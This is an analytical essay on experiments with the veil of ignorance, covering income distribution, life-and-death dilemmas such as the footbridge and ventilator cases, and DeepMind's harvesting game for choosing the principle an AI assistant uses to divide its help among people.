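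### After people learn their position

Respondents' real backgrounds made little difference in the Indian experiment or in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's. But people who differ in status also differ in upbringing, politics and much else, so it is hard to isolate the effect of status by comparing them.

Vuletich, Gray and Payne (2023), in *People's Preferences for Inequality Respond Instantly to Changes in Status*, solved this problem by assigning status at random. In two experiments with 138 participants in total, people voted on how to distribute rewards in a small simulated society. They voted first behind a veil, then again after a game of chance gave them a high or low position. Their positions changed repeatedly over five rounds.

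Behind the veil, participants preferred an unequal distribution that favoured the top. Those who were then placed at the top were satisfied with it, while those placed at the bottom wanted more equality. Participants' preferences changed when their status changed. The preferences of rich and poor also moved further apart as inequality grew, mainly because people in low positions demanded more equality.

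The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance*, took this as evidence against Rawls. It argued that the inequality people chose behind the veil should have great ethical weight, and that the later demand for equality looks self-interested.

The loyalty of the people at the top to their original choice shows little, because self-interest also gave them a reason to be satisfied. In that position, they were never asked to stand by a rule that hurt them. The people at the bottom were, and they changed their minds. The choice therefore lacked reflective endorsement from the people who most needed a justification for it.

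The participants' preferences followed their current status, which suggests that they changed their minds out of self-interest more than from a lasting lesson about being at the bottom. If they had learned such a lesson, they should have gone on wanting more equality after moving up. Even so, it isn't clear that an AI should enforce their earlier vote. People may enjoy a large prize in a game of chance without wanting a society with large fortunes, and nobody in the experiment had to live on the lowest reward.

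### Principles that people give up

The people in the simulated society changed their minds when their interests changed, but people also abandon principles when they have nothing to gain. Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2023) studied this in *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*, with 2,295 participants in Britain who acted as impartial spectators, not from behind a veil.

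Each participant read one of five principles for comparing income distributions, along with its exact opposite, and could adopt either, both or neither. An adopted principle might determine what ten strangers in another country were paid. Participants then made eight choices between pairs of distributions for those strangers. Half of the participants saw up to three conflicts between their choices and a principle they had adopted, and for each conflict they could change the principle, the choice, both or neither.

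| Principle | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the lowest income | 50% | 10% |
| Raise total income | 48% | 14% |
| Reduce inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient | 28% | 5% |
| Move income from richer to poorer if none is lost | 54% | 35% |
| Help the poorer even if some income is lost | 41% | 13% |

Four-fifths of the people who supported maximin, the principle of raising the lowest income, gave it up. The principle sounds appealing until people see what it requires others to lose, which helps to explain why it can look popular in one study and unpopular in another. The principle of raising total income fared little better, so the result doesn't favour maximisation either.

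Support held up best for the principle of moving income from richer to poorer people when none is lost in the transfer. This resembles the birthday cake example, in which equality doesn't reduce the total. Principles that force a choice between equality and a larger total lost most of their support.

Nielsen and Rehbeck used the same method in 2022 to study rules of rational choice for individuals, such as consistency between gambles, and most of their participants kept the rule and corrected the choice. This suggests that the participants who dropped their principles of justice weren't just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. People seem to regard breaking a rule of rationality as their own mistake, but take breaking a principle of justice as a sign that the principle is wrong.

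The falls in support still exaggerate how often the principles fail. Andersson and colleagues designed the pairs of distributions to make conflicts likely, and they counted a principle as abandoned if a participant rejected it in at least one of the three conflicts. A participant might think maximin is a good guide in ordinary cases but reject it in an extreme one. The study also left out the floor constraint, the principle that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose, because it was too complex to state in general terms.

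For an AI developer, the order of the questions matters. Asking people only for principles would have shown 50% support for maximin, but an AI that then followed maximin would make choices that most of those supporters reject once they see them. Asking only for choices is also a problem, because some participants decided that their choice was the mistake, especially when it conflicted with the principle of transfers without loss. Showing people the conflicts between their principles and choices, and letting them revise, takes longer but reveals which of the two they are prepared to defend.

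### Mistakes and disagreements

Researchers can remove some of these distortions by stating incomes in money, keeping the odds equal, telling respondents plainly that they could hold any position, and checking that they understand the choice. They can also ask the same question in two equivalent forms, as Eriksson and Simpson did, and treat a large difference between the answers as a sign that neither is ready to use. A pair of identical gambles with the twins' roles reversed would serve the same purpose.

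Better questions can reveal more disagreement. When Eriksson and Simpson compared political groups, the ideal ratio between the poorest and richest fifths was 1:3 among liberals and 1:5 among conservatives when both groups answered in percentages. When they answered in dollars, the ratios were 1:50 and 1:200. If households in the richest fifth have $1 million each, liberals would give those in the poorest fifth $20,000 and conservatives would give them $5,000. The percentage question, which was harder to answer, had hidden this fourfold difference by pushing everyone towards similar numbers. This weakens Ariely's conclusion that Americans largely agree about justice, since that conclusion was based on answers in percentages.

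In the British experiment, reflection brought people's views slightly closer together. Andersson and colleagues asked participants afterwards how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 100, that society should aim to equalise incomes. The standard deviation of the answers was 27.6 among those who had not been offered a chance to resolve their conflicts and 25.9 among those who had. The effect was larger among people who had considered maximin, though most of their disagreement remained: the standard deviation of their views on a basic income was 31.7 without that chance and 26.3 with it.

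Some of the remaining disagreement is a conflict of interests, which no wording can remove. People at the top and bottom of the simulated society voted on the same rewards, and they could want different things even if they understood the game perfectly. A designer who uses the votes they cast behind the veil has decided that those votes should count for more than the ones they cast later, and the people who lost out can reasonably ask why.

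## What does the veil do to judgements about life, death and charity?

People who don't know what their income will be mostly want some protection for those at the bottom, even if it lowers the average income. In decisions about who should live, the veil leads people towards saving the larger number, even if that means sacrificing someone. Psychologists have mainly studied this by asking people to reason from behind the veil and then checking whether doing so changes their later moral judgements.

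### Choosing first, judging afterwards

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be anyone affected by a decision, and said what they would want out of pure self-interest. They then judged the ordinary version of the same case, which included no odds. In the simplest experiments, a control group judged only the ordinary version.

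One case was the footbridge dilemma from moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push someone off a footbridge into its path. Few people normally approve of pushing. But someone equally likely to be any of the six people has a 5 in 6 chance of living if the person on the footbridge is pushed, and a 1 in 6 chance if not.

The medical case, as the careers site Ladders describes it, was about taking oxygen away from one patient to save nine. In the charity case, which Huang explained in Marketplace's *Want to be fair? Try ignorance* (2020), Americans decided whether a $200 donation should cure blindness in one American or in two Indians. The last case involved a self-driving car that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger.

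| Case | Option that helps more people | Chooser's chance of a good outcome with that option | With the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Push one person to save five | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Medical | Take one patient's oxygen to save nine | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Charity | Cure two Indians instead of one American | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Self-driving car | Kill the passenger to save nine pedestrians | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

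In all four cases, people who had done the exercise were more likely to favour the greater good when they later answered the ordinary question. The charity result is the most useful for judging real behaviour, because the donation was real. It also shows that the effect isn't limited to cases where someone has to be killed, since the American participants only had to overcome a preference for helping fellow Americans.

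### What the controls rule out

Besides thinking impartially, people doing the exercise do several other things that might explain the change in their judgements. They work with probabilities, pay attention to the numbers, and imagine being someone else. They also answer a preliminary question before the main one, and their first answer may pull the second towards it, an effect called anchoring.

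In the fifth experiment, with 735 participants, Huang and colleagues gave the control group an exercise too. The veil group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the car's passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of the nine pedestrians. The control group imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 1 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian. Both groups had to calculate odds and consider both roles, but only the veil group had an equal chance of being each person. In the second stage, the veil group approved more strongly than the control group of a car that minimises deaths.

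This is good evidence that arithmetic and imagining other people's positions aren't enough to produce the effect. It is weaker evidence that impartiality produces it, because reversing the odds also reverses the selfish answer. In the control group, someone who wants to live should want the car to stay on course, since that gives them a 9 in 10 chance of surviving. If everyone repeated their first answer in the second stage, the veil group would approve of swerving and the control group would not, which is also what the theory of impartiality predicts. Huang and colleagues report that such anchoring doesn't explain their results, but the control group with reversed odds can't establish this on its own.

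### Who should get the last ventilator?

During the first wave of COVID-19, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues used the same method on a question that hospitals feared they would have to answer (*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, 2021). Staff are already preparing a 65-year-old patient for the last ventilator when a 25-year-old arrives who also needs it. Whichever patient gets the ventilator will live to 80, and the other will die. Is it morally acceptable to give it to the younger one?

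The veil group first imagined an even chance of being either patient. In the first study, with 414 participants, 66% of this group then judged it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of the control group. In a larger repetition, the figures were 61% and 53%. (The abstract gives the size of the second study as 1,276, which was the target, but the main analysis covers 1,256 people.)

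The second study had enough older participants to compare age groups:

| Participant's age | Acceptable, without the exercise | Acceptable, after the exercise | Wanted it for the younger patient behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% | 83% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% | 75% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% | 62% |

Without the veil-of-ignorance exercise, people's views followed their interests, and the oldest group was half as likely as the youngest to accept giving priority to the younger patient. After the exercise, the difference between the age groups disappeared. The older participants still knew their own age when they gave their final judgement, so it is closer to reflective endorsement than to a choice made only behind the veil. However, their own access to a ventilator was not at stake.

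The reversal depends on only 37 participants aged 60 or over who did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks. Another 37 did it and failed a check. Across all ages, 45% of the veil group failed at least one check, compared with 13% of the control group, although the veil group had two to pass instead of one. With everyone included, support among people aged 60 or over still rises from 33% to 55%, so the result isn't an effect of the exclusions. But the exercise confused almost half of the people who did it, so it needs a better explanation before anyone uses it to set policy.

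Behind the veil, the chooser lives to 80 or dies at 25 if the hospital follows "first come, first served", and lives to 80 or dies at 65 if it favours the younger patient. The second policy is better for anyone who wants a longer life, whatever their attitude to risk, yet 38% of the over-60s didn't choose it. Perhaps they could not imagine being 25, or thought it wrong to pass over a patient whom staff were already preparing. Either way, the instruction to consider only their own interests didn't fully work.

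The answers also don't give a hospital all it would need to know. Someone who finds it acceptable to favour the younger patient may find it equally acceptable to favour the older one. An AI that allocated ventilators would have to pick one of them, and a majority for "acceptable" isn't enough to determine which.

### Is the exercise only a gamble?

Rose Martin, Petko Kusev and their colleagues object that the first stage isn't a moral exercise at all. They make the argument most fully in *Moral Decision Making* (2021), where they point out that participants receive exact odds and an instruction to be selfish. In the car case, participants can have a 9 in 10 chance of living or a 9 in 10 chance of dying. On this view, people choose the safer option, which happens to be the utilitarian one, and their choice doesn't show whether they care about the pedestrians.

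Martin and colleagues are mistaken to call swerving the risk-averse option and staying on course the risk-seeking one. The two options differ only in the chance of surviving. Even someone who loves risk would prefer a 9 in 10 chance of living to a 1 in 10 chance, so attitudes to risk can't decide the answer.

The complaint about self-interest is stronger. When 77% of participants behind the veil want the ventilator to go to the younger patient, they are saying what they want for themselves, and it would be a mistake to report this as a moral view. Huang and colleagues use self-interest deliberately, as Rawls and Harsanyi did, and count only the judgement participants make afterwards, without the odds or the instruction to consider only their own interests. The objection would apply to that judgement only if people carried their selfish answer over into it.

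The reversed-odds experiment leaves open the possibility that people merely repeated their first answer, but the ventilator results count against it. If they had, the youngest group should have favoured the younger patient much more, because 83% of them had just chosen that option for themselves. Their support was 62%, slightly below the 66% in the control group, a difference that could be chance. The large change came among older people, whose own interests had biased their judgement against the younger patient. This pattern fits the removal of a bias much better than anchoring on the first answer.

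In the second study, 77% of participants behind the veil wanted the doctor to give the ventilator to the younger patient, but only 61% of the same participants then called that decision acceptable. At least 16% therefore wanted the doctor to do something that they went on to judge unacceptable.

### The passenger and the pedestrian

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik also proposed a replacement for the exercise. They started from a 2016 finding by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues that people approve of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, but would rather buy one that protects its passenger. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin and colleagues suspected that this inconsistency came from the wording, because Bonnefon's scenarios put the participant inside the car, although car buyers are sometimes pedestrians too.

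In two experiments with 300 participants each, a car with one passenger was about to hit ten pedestrians. Some participants read that they were the passenger. Others read that they could be the passenger or one of the pedestrians. Two further groups read the same texts about a stranger. Everyone then rated how moral it would be to program the car to swerve or to stay on course, and divided an imaginary £50,000 between the two kinds of car. These are the average amounts for the car that swerves:

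| Who is in the scenario | Experiment 1a | Experiment 1b |
|---|---|---|
| You, as the passenger | £20,000 | £22,000 |
| You, as the passenger or a pedestrian | £40,000 | £39,200 |
| A stranger, as the passenger | £30,300 | £30,700 |
| A stranger, as the passenger or a pedestrian | £41,400 | £40,400 |

Once people read about both roles, they put most of their money on the car they judged more moral, and the difference between their choices for themselves and for a stranger largely disappeared. Moral ratings changed in the same direction. In the first experiment, swerving scored 5.0 points higher than staying on course when the text mentioned both roles, and 1.2 points higher when it mentioned only the passenger. In a third experiment, which asked about willingness to buy and ride in the cars and included scenarios with a family member, participants also consistently preferred saving more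 people.

Martin and colleagues describe their version as a fairer veil, with a 50% chance of being the passenger and a 50% chance of being a pedestrian. With those odds, your chance of surviving is the same whether or not the car swerves, so self-interest gives you no reason to prefer either choice. This is useful for removing the selfish motive, but it isn't impartial in Harsanyi's sense because you aren't equally likely to be each person. The passenger gets a weight of one half, while each of the ten pedestrians gets one twentieth.

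It's also doubtful that participants used those odds. They read that they could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians, but weren't given a probability. Someone who counted eleven people could reasonably conclude that swerving gave them a 10 in 11 chance of living, and so would again have a selfish reason to prefer it.

The groups that read about a stranger provide better evidence, since their own lives weren't at stake in the scenario. Mentioning both roles still raised their spending on the car that swerves by about £10,000, so self-interest isn't necessary for the effect. Similarly, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that participants became less selfish with money after a reminder that they might have had the other role.

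The two teams disagree about whether perspective-taking explains the results, but they tested different things. Martin and colleagues compared one perspective with two, and found that adding the second makes people more willing to save the larger number. In Huang and colleagues' reversed-odds experiment, both groups had two perspectives, and the odds attached to each one affected people's choices. Both findings can be true, because people who read only about the passenger overlook the pedestrians, while people who expect to be the passenger may remember the pedestrians but give them too little weight.

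### Why the larger number wins here

These results are consistent with the preference for a guaranteed minimum in the income experiments, because the options are different. If you are equally likely to be any of n people, and k of them will survive, your chance of surviving is k/n. When death is the only bad outcome and all survivors fare equally well, your best option is therefore the one that saves the most people.

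Preferring to save the five doesn't depend on accepting Harsanyi's theory. A person who weights probabilities cautiously, as Buchak allows, still prefers a 5 in 6 chance of survival to a 1 in 6 chance. Simple maximin treats the two footbridge options as equal because someone dies in both, but breaking the tie by comparing the next-worst-off favours saving the five. The theories also favour the same policy in the ventilator case, since the shortest life is 65 years under that policy and 25 under the other.

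The same agreement would appear with money if the options were as limited. Suppose six people can each have £60,000 or nothing, and the choice is between giving the money to five of them or to only one. Supporters of a guaranteed minimum, maximin and the highest average would have no reason to disagree. They disagree in the income experiments because money can move from the richest to the poorest, so a chooser can accept a lower average to insure against being poor. In the footbridge case, no option guarantees everyone a minimum.

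Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. The choices behind the veil give this view little support. Most people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge know that pushing him would save more lives. They object to killing him as a means of saving the others, and a question about their own chance of survival gives them no reason to raise that objection. The judgements they made afterwards are better evidence, because people could then raise the objection and some chose not to.

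Where people have no such objection, the veil may change their judgements little. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing intensive care for newborns, the overwhelming majority chose to send a lifeboat to save five people instead of one. Some egalitarian philosophers would toss a coin, to give everyone an equal chance. Behind the veil, a chooser who could be any of the six has a 50% chance of rescue with the coin toss and an 83% chance if the boat goes to the five. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice*, the survey found no difference between utilitarian and veil wordings in the two scenarios where it compared them.

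### When the risk can be shared

A better comparison with income needs a third option that spreads the danger. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, gave one to 239 Italian participants. A self-driving car with one passenger is about to hit three pedestrians, and it can make one of three manoeuvres with different chances of survival:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average |
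|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| Save the most people | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% |
| Raise the lowest chance | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% |

When participants first saw the percentages without roles attached, 64% chose to save the most people and 33% chose to raise the lowest chance. They then saw which percentages belonged to the passenger and the pedestrians, still without knowing which person they would be. Support for saving the most people fell to 52%, and support for raising the lowest chance rose to 42%.

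Bruno and colleagues call the first version Rawls's thick veil and the second Harsanyi's thin one. They had expected the opposite change. But the first version hides only the labels. Participants kept their own values and could still work out the odds, so the result is weak evidence of what Rawls's parties would do. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, so some people may have changed their answer only because they had a second chance to think about it.

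The popularity of the third manoeuvre is more informative. A cautious person can have a selfish reason to accept a lower average income, because an extra pound is worth less to the rich than to the poor, but that reason doesn't apply to chances of survival. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four people, and who chooses the third manoeuvre to raise the lowest chance of survival, cuts their own chance from 74.5% to 52%. If they take the instructions to mean an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, the third manoeuvre gives them about a 49% chance, the lowest of the three manoeuvres.

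Some of these participants probably didn't combine the chance of being each person with that person's chance of survival. Others may have thought that everyone should have a reasonable chance, which is the intuition behind tossing a coin for the kidney machine. In Grant and colleagues' theory, an observer with a logarithmic φ values saving the most at about 31% and raising the lowest chance at about 48%, so she too prefers raising the lowest chance. When the danger can be shared, a substantial minority want to share it, even if fewer people can be expected to survive.

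Finally, Bruno and colleagues told half of the participants that they were the passenger and the other half that they were the first pedestrian. Among the pedestrians, 72% chose to save the most people, which had been the most popular rule behind the veil. That rule lost most of its support among the passengers, who would almost certainly die under it. Only 28% of them chose it, and 44% chose to raise the lowest chance.

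## What did people choose for an AI assistant?

An AI assistant that serves several people constantly has to divide its time between them, whereas a self-driving car rarely has to choose whom to hit. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind studied the assistant's more ordinary problem. Gabriel, a member of the team, had earlier guessed that people who didn't know their position might insist on AI that benefits the worst-off. The experiments tested a small version of that guess on people who believed their pay depended on what they chose.

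### The harvesting game

The team recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five studies through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant joined a group of four players, and each player had a field of trees to harvest for a cash bonus. The computer randomly assigned the fields, which ranged from very sparse to dense. An AI assistant would add to the harvest, and the participant chose one of two principles for it to follow.

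In the instructions, the prioritarian principle was to collect trees for whichever players were "most disadvantaged" when the round began, and the maximisation principle was to "Collect as many trees as possible". An assistant following the maximisation principle would help the players who were already doing well, because it could gather more where trees were plentiful. Participants also saw a bar chart of the harvests under each principle and answered two paid questions that tested their understanding.

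Participants in the control group learned which field was theirs before choosing a principle, while those behind the veil learned it after choosing. This is a thin veil, since participants could see how each principle would treat every field.

The instructions said the other three players were people, but they were bots. Participants also read that they had been picked at random to decide for the group and that nobody else would find out who had decided, so they had no reason to act generously just to impress the others. At the end, the team revealed the deception and paid everyone the full harvesting bonus of £1.50, so nobody lost money by being generous.

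Study 3 used an immersive version of the game. Participants steered a blue figure around their field with the keyboard and harvested trees for 60 seconds, while the AI assistant moved between fields. The other players' figures replayed the movements of earlier participants. In the instructions, participants learned what each principle did from videos of the assistant at work instead of bar charts.

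### How much difference the veil made

The table shows the results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column covers a second choice, which participants made once they knew their position.

| Study | Version | People analysed | Choosing the prioritarian principle | Keeping a choice against one's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 209 | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) | 8.6 (2.3–34.0) |
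| 2 | Basic, with more people | 776 | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) | 3.8 (1.9–7.7) |
| 3 | Immersive | 707 | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) | 3.3 (1.1–10.5) |
| 4 | Players know the others are bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) | No clear difference |
| 5 | Principles labelled only A and B | 196 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In study 2, the odds of choosing the prioritarian principle were 2.6 times as high behind the veil as in the control group. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who don't. If half of the control group had chosen the principle, about 72% of the people behind the veil would have chosen it.

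Studies 2 and 3 give the best estimates of the effect's size because they were the largest and were preregistered. The ratio of 9.3 comes from only 209 people, and its interval ranges from a moderate effect to a very large one.

The odds ratios also depend on what the veil group is compared with. In the chart that Gabriel and McKee published with their summary, almost 75% of participants behind the veil chose the prioritarian principle, compared with only about 25% of the control group. Each principle helps about half of the players, so about half of the control group should have chosen the prioritarian one if they had thought only of themselves. Perhaps many players with sparse fields wanted the larger total harvest anyway. The 25% may also be a statistical estimate for control participants in one particular field, since the team's model took their fields into account. If that field was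 dense, the odds ratio exaggerates the difference between the two groups as a whole.

### When the principles had no descriptions

In study 5, the team removed the descriptions and called the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B". Participants still saw the bar charts, but the veil no longer made a clear difference to their choices (p = 0.21).

Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to reason morally about a principle unless someone describes it in words. Another explanation is that the original descriptions weren't neutral, since one mentioned disadvantaged players and the other only trees. Both groups read the same words, but control participants also knew which principle would benefit them more. Participants behind the veil didn't know this, so the wording may have influenced them more. A researcher could test this by describing the maximisation principle in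 terms of people too, such as "Help the players who will gain most from it".

With 196 people, the study may also have been too small to detect an effect as modest as those in studies 2 and 3.

The public summaries omit this result. Gabriel and McKee write that people behind the veil preferred to help the disadvantaged in all five variations. That could be true if most of the veil group in study 5 chose the prioritarian principle and the control group chose it about as often. Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*, wrongly reports that the groups differed in all five studies.

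Similar evidence comes from a more realistic setting, an employment agency that has to allocate places with job coaches. *Utility on the brain* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants used a framework that stated how much each group was assumed to benefit and raised the question of who deserved help. They chose different measures of fairness from participants without this guidance. Because the description of a principle can affect the result, an AI developer who asks the public to choose one needs to try several descriptions.

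### Fairness or insurance?

A selfish player behind the veil also has a reason to choose the prioritarian principle, because it insures them against getting a sparse field. Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness influenced the choice more than this self-interest did. After each round, they asked participants why they had chosen their principle. Two annotators, who did not know which group a participant was in, marked the answers that mentioned fairness, equality or equitability, and a third settled disagreements. In every study except the one with known bots, people behind the veil gave such reasons more often than the control group, with odds ratios between 1.7 and 2.4.

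The team then measured how well these explanations predicted choices behind the veil. Their score, Nagelkerke's R², is 0% when a piece of information doesn't help to predict the choice and 100% when it predicts the choice perfectly. In study 1, fairness explanations scored 51.2%, attitude to risk scored 6.5%, and two measures of political orientation scored 2.5% and 1.0%.

Participants gave their reasons after making the choice and seeing the result, so the gap between 51.2% and 6.5% is not decisive evidence that fairness influenced them. Someone who has just chosen to help the most disadvantaged will easily think of fairness as a reason, whatever their motive was. Suppose 70 out of 100 people choose the prioritarian principle purely as insurance, and 53 of them later say that it seemed fair, as do 2 of the 30 who chose maximisation. Fairness would then score about 52%, even though it hadn't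 influenced anyone's choice.

The measure of risk attitudes has the opposite weakness. It came from a short questionnaire, and how cautious people think they are in general poorly predicts how they will treat one small gamble. A gamble with the same payoffs as the game, like those used in Mannheim and Xiamen, would have been a better test.

Study 4 comes close to such a gamble. The team told participants truthfully that the other players were bots, so nobody else could gain or lose money. The veil still increased support for the prioritarian principle, which suggests that people chose it partly as insurance. But participants continued to mention fairness, and these explanations predicted their choices better than risk attitudes did (29.8% against 8.9%). It is hard to know what they meant by being fair to a bot. Some may follow a habit of fairness without asking who benefits, while others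 may call a gamble fair if they do reasonably well whichever field they get.

Concern for other people probably mattered too. Behind the veil, participants in study 2, who believed they were playing with people, mentioned fairness more often than those in study 4 who knew they were playing with bots (odds ratio 1.7).

One participant explained that they didn't know whether they would get a field with more or fewer trees, and added, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." "Might as well" suggests that this person would have cared less about fairness if they had known which principle would benefit them more. If many participants thought this way, the veil only removed the information they needed to favor themselves, without making them more generous. That may be enough for a method of choosing principles.

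Weidinger and colleagues propose that the veil makes people think about fairness, which leads them to help the worst-off. Studies 4 and 5 don't fit this explanation well. When players knew the others were bots, the veil changed their choices but had no clear effect on how often they mentioned fairness. When the principles had no descriptions, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often, but their choices did not clearly change. Both studies were small, and larger ones might show the two effects together.

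### How many trees did fairness cost?

Whether insurance could explain the votes depends on how much larger the total harvest was under the maximisation principle. The main article doesn't report the number of trees, but an invented example shows why it matters. Suppose the four fields yield 10, 20, 60 and 80 trees without help. Under the prioritarian principle, the assistant adds 10 trees to each of the two sparse fields. Under the maximisation principle, it adds a larger number to each of the two dense ones. The table shows how risk-averse a completely selfish player would have to be to choose the prioritarian principle behind the veil, if they go by expected utility and treat their harvest as their whole income:

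| Trees added to each dense field | Average harvest, prioritarian | Average harvest, maximisation | Relative risk aversion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 47.5 | 48.5 | More than 0.13 |
| 20 | 47.5 | 52.5 | More than 0.48 |
| 40 | 47.5 | 62.5 | More than 0.89 |

The average choice in the Mannheim gamble, which also involved small sums, corresponded to a relative risk aversion of about 0.4. A player that cautious would choose the prioritarian principle in the first row and maximisation in the other two. A majority for the prioritarian principle would therefore be weak evidence of concern for fairness if the principle meant one fewer tree per player, and much stronger evidence if it meant 15 fewer.

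The size of the loss matters to an AI developer as well. A participant who wants the assistant to help the poorest players when that means losing a few trees may not want it to when the loss is larger. To find their limit, a researcher would have to repeat the choice with different harvests, as the grandchild studies do with incomes.

### Keeping the choice after the veil is lifted

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choices, which the researchers call reflective endorsement. After the round, the computer picked a new field for each participant. The researchers then asked participants, who now knew their position, which principle they would choose if they played again from there.

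The test focused on people whose principle had just helped them but would not help them in the new field. For example, a participant might have chosen the prioritarian principle, played in a sparse field, and then moved to a dense one. Keeping the principle would now mean giving up the assistant's help. The same was true of someone who had chosen maximisation in a dense field and then moved to a sparse one. In study 2, 262 people were in one of these situations. The table shows how many of them kept their principle:

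| Principle chosen, and new field | Behind the veil | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian, now in a dense field | 66% | 30% |
| Maximisation, now in a sparse field | 29% | 33% |

People who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil were much more likely to keep it than people in the control group. But choosing behind the veil didn't make people more likely to keep maximisation. About 71% of those who had chosen it abandoned it once it stopped helping them. Vuletich and colleagues saw something similar in their simulated society, where people who landed at the bottom turned against the inequality they had chosen behind the veil.

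However, the comparison with the control group is not quite fair. Control participants knew their field when they first chose, so many of those helped by their principle had picked it because it helped them, and would switch when their interests changed. Participants behind the veil could not choose this way, so those helped by their principle were a more mixed group.

To estimate how much this matters, suppose that out of every 100 people, 22 always choose the prioritarian principle, 26 always choose maximisation, and 52 choose whichever helps them when they know their field. This mixture reproduces the control group's 30% and 33%. Behind the veil, the 52 don't know which principle will help them. Weidinger and colleagues report that a majority behind the veil chose the prioritarian principle, so at least 28 of the 52 must have joined the 22 who always do. If those who joined follow their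 own interests once they know their field, at most 22 out of 50, or 44%, will keep the principle in a dense field. The actual figure was 66%. The difference in who was compared can explain part of the result, but choosing behind the veil seems to have changed some people's later choices too.

The second choice was also hypothetical, so keeping the prioritarian principle cost no money, and we don't know how many people behind the veil would have kept it if they had to pay. This doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because the control group's second choice was hypothetical too, and 70% of its members who had chosen the prioritarian principle switched.

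The order of the questions may also have contributed. Participants explained their first choice just before making the second, and switching would look more inconsistent after writing that helping the disadvantaged is fair than after writing that they wanted more trees. In the first three studies, people behind the veil who mentioned fairness were more likely to keep their choice, with odds ratios of 7.6 (from only 27 people), 4.8 and 3.3. Weidinger and colleagues take this as a sign that fairness makes choices more stable, but a wish to appear consistent could produce the same pattern.

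In the immersive game, a skilled player in a sparse field could harvest more than a slow one in a denser field, so it was unclear who was disadvantaged. The team therefore left 421 of the 707 participants out of this part of the analysis, which leaves less evidence from the game.

The test also excludes people who chose the prioritarian principle behind the veil and then got a dense field. The assistant had already passed them over once, when they thought real money was at stake. Asking whether they would make the same sacrifice again if they moved to the other dense field might measure commitment better than asking people who had so far only gained from their principle.

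### What the choice left out

Weidinger and colleagues describe the prioritarian principle both as helping the worst-off and as making the lowest harvest as high as possible, which is maximin. Because participants chose between this principle and only one alternative, choosing it doesn't show which of the two they wanted. Someone who gives a little extra weight to the poor may make the same choice as someone who would sacrifice any number of trees for the poorest player.

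Participants also couldn't choose a floor constraint, which most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred when it was available. A participant who wanted the assistant to bring everyone up to a decent harvest and then collect as much as possible could choose only one of those goals. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing mixed principles like this one, along with simple principles of equality, such as having the assistant spend the same amount of time with everyone.

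Even a clear vote for maximin would support only part of Rawls's theory. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes his principles as also protecting basic liberties and fair opportunity. Neither was at stake in the harvesting game, but both would be if an AI decided what people may read and which job applicants get an interview.

It also isn't clear that the assistant being an AI affected participants' choices, because none of the five studies had a human assistant for comparison. People might have given a hired farmhand the same instructions. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that answers could change if one of the players owned the AI, or if the AI were more capable. Ownership could matter a lot, since companies and paying customers usually expect an assistant to work for them first.

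### Other people and other AI systems

All participants lived in the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had completed at least 200 earlier studies on Prolific, so they were unusually experienced at tasks like this. The team also excluded the 407 people who failed a comprehension check, about 16% of those recruited. The grandchild studies found similar levels of caution in Sweden and India, which is some reason to expect the result to hold in other countries, but those questions were about income, not AI.

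The distributive principle people prefer may also depend on what the AI does. In the self-driving car experiment by Bruno and colleagues, saving the most people was more popular behind the veil than raising the lowest chance of survival. This result fits Gabriel's expectation that the right principles would vary with the application.

In the harvesting game, every player benefits when the assistant works in their field, but real users may not want an AI's help. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) studied attitudes to AI systems that can speed up decisions about welfare benefits but make them less accurate. People who claimed benefits were more averse to these systems than people who didn't, whatever the balance between speed and accuracy. A veil of ignorance doesn't give people the experience of being in another position, so someone who has never claimed benefits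 might imagine that a claimant would welcome a faster decision, and choose a system that actual claimants dislike.

In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel called their work a proof of concept with a relatively small number of British participants. They said experiments like theirs can't settle the principles for AI without democratically legitimate procedures, but they still thought giving priority to the worst-off was a good starting point. The researchers also told Dolan that they would like to see the experiment repeated in other regions and with other uses of AI.

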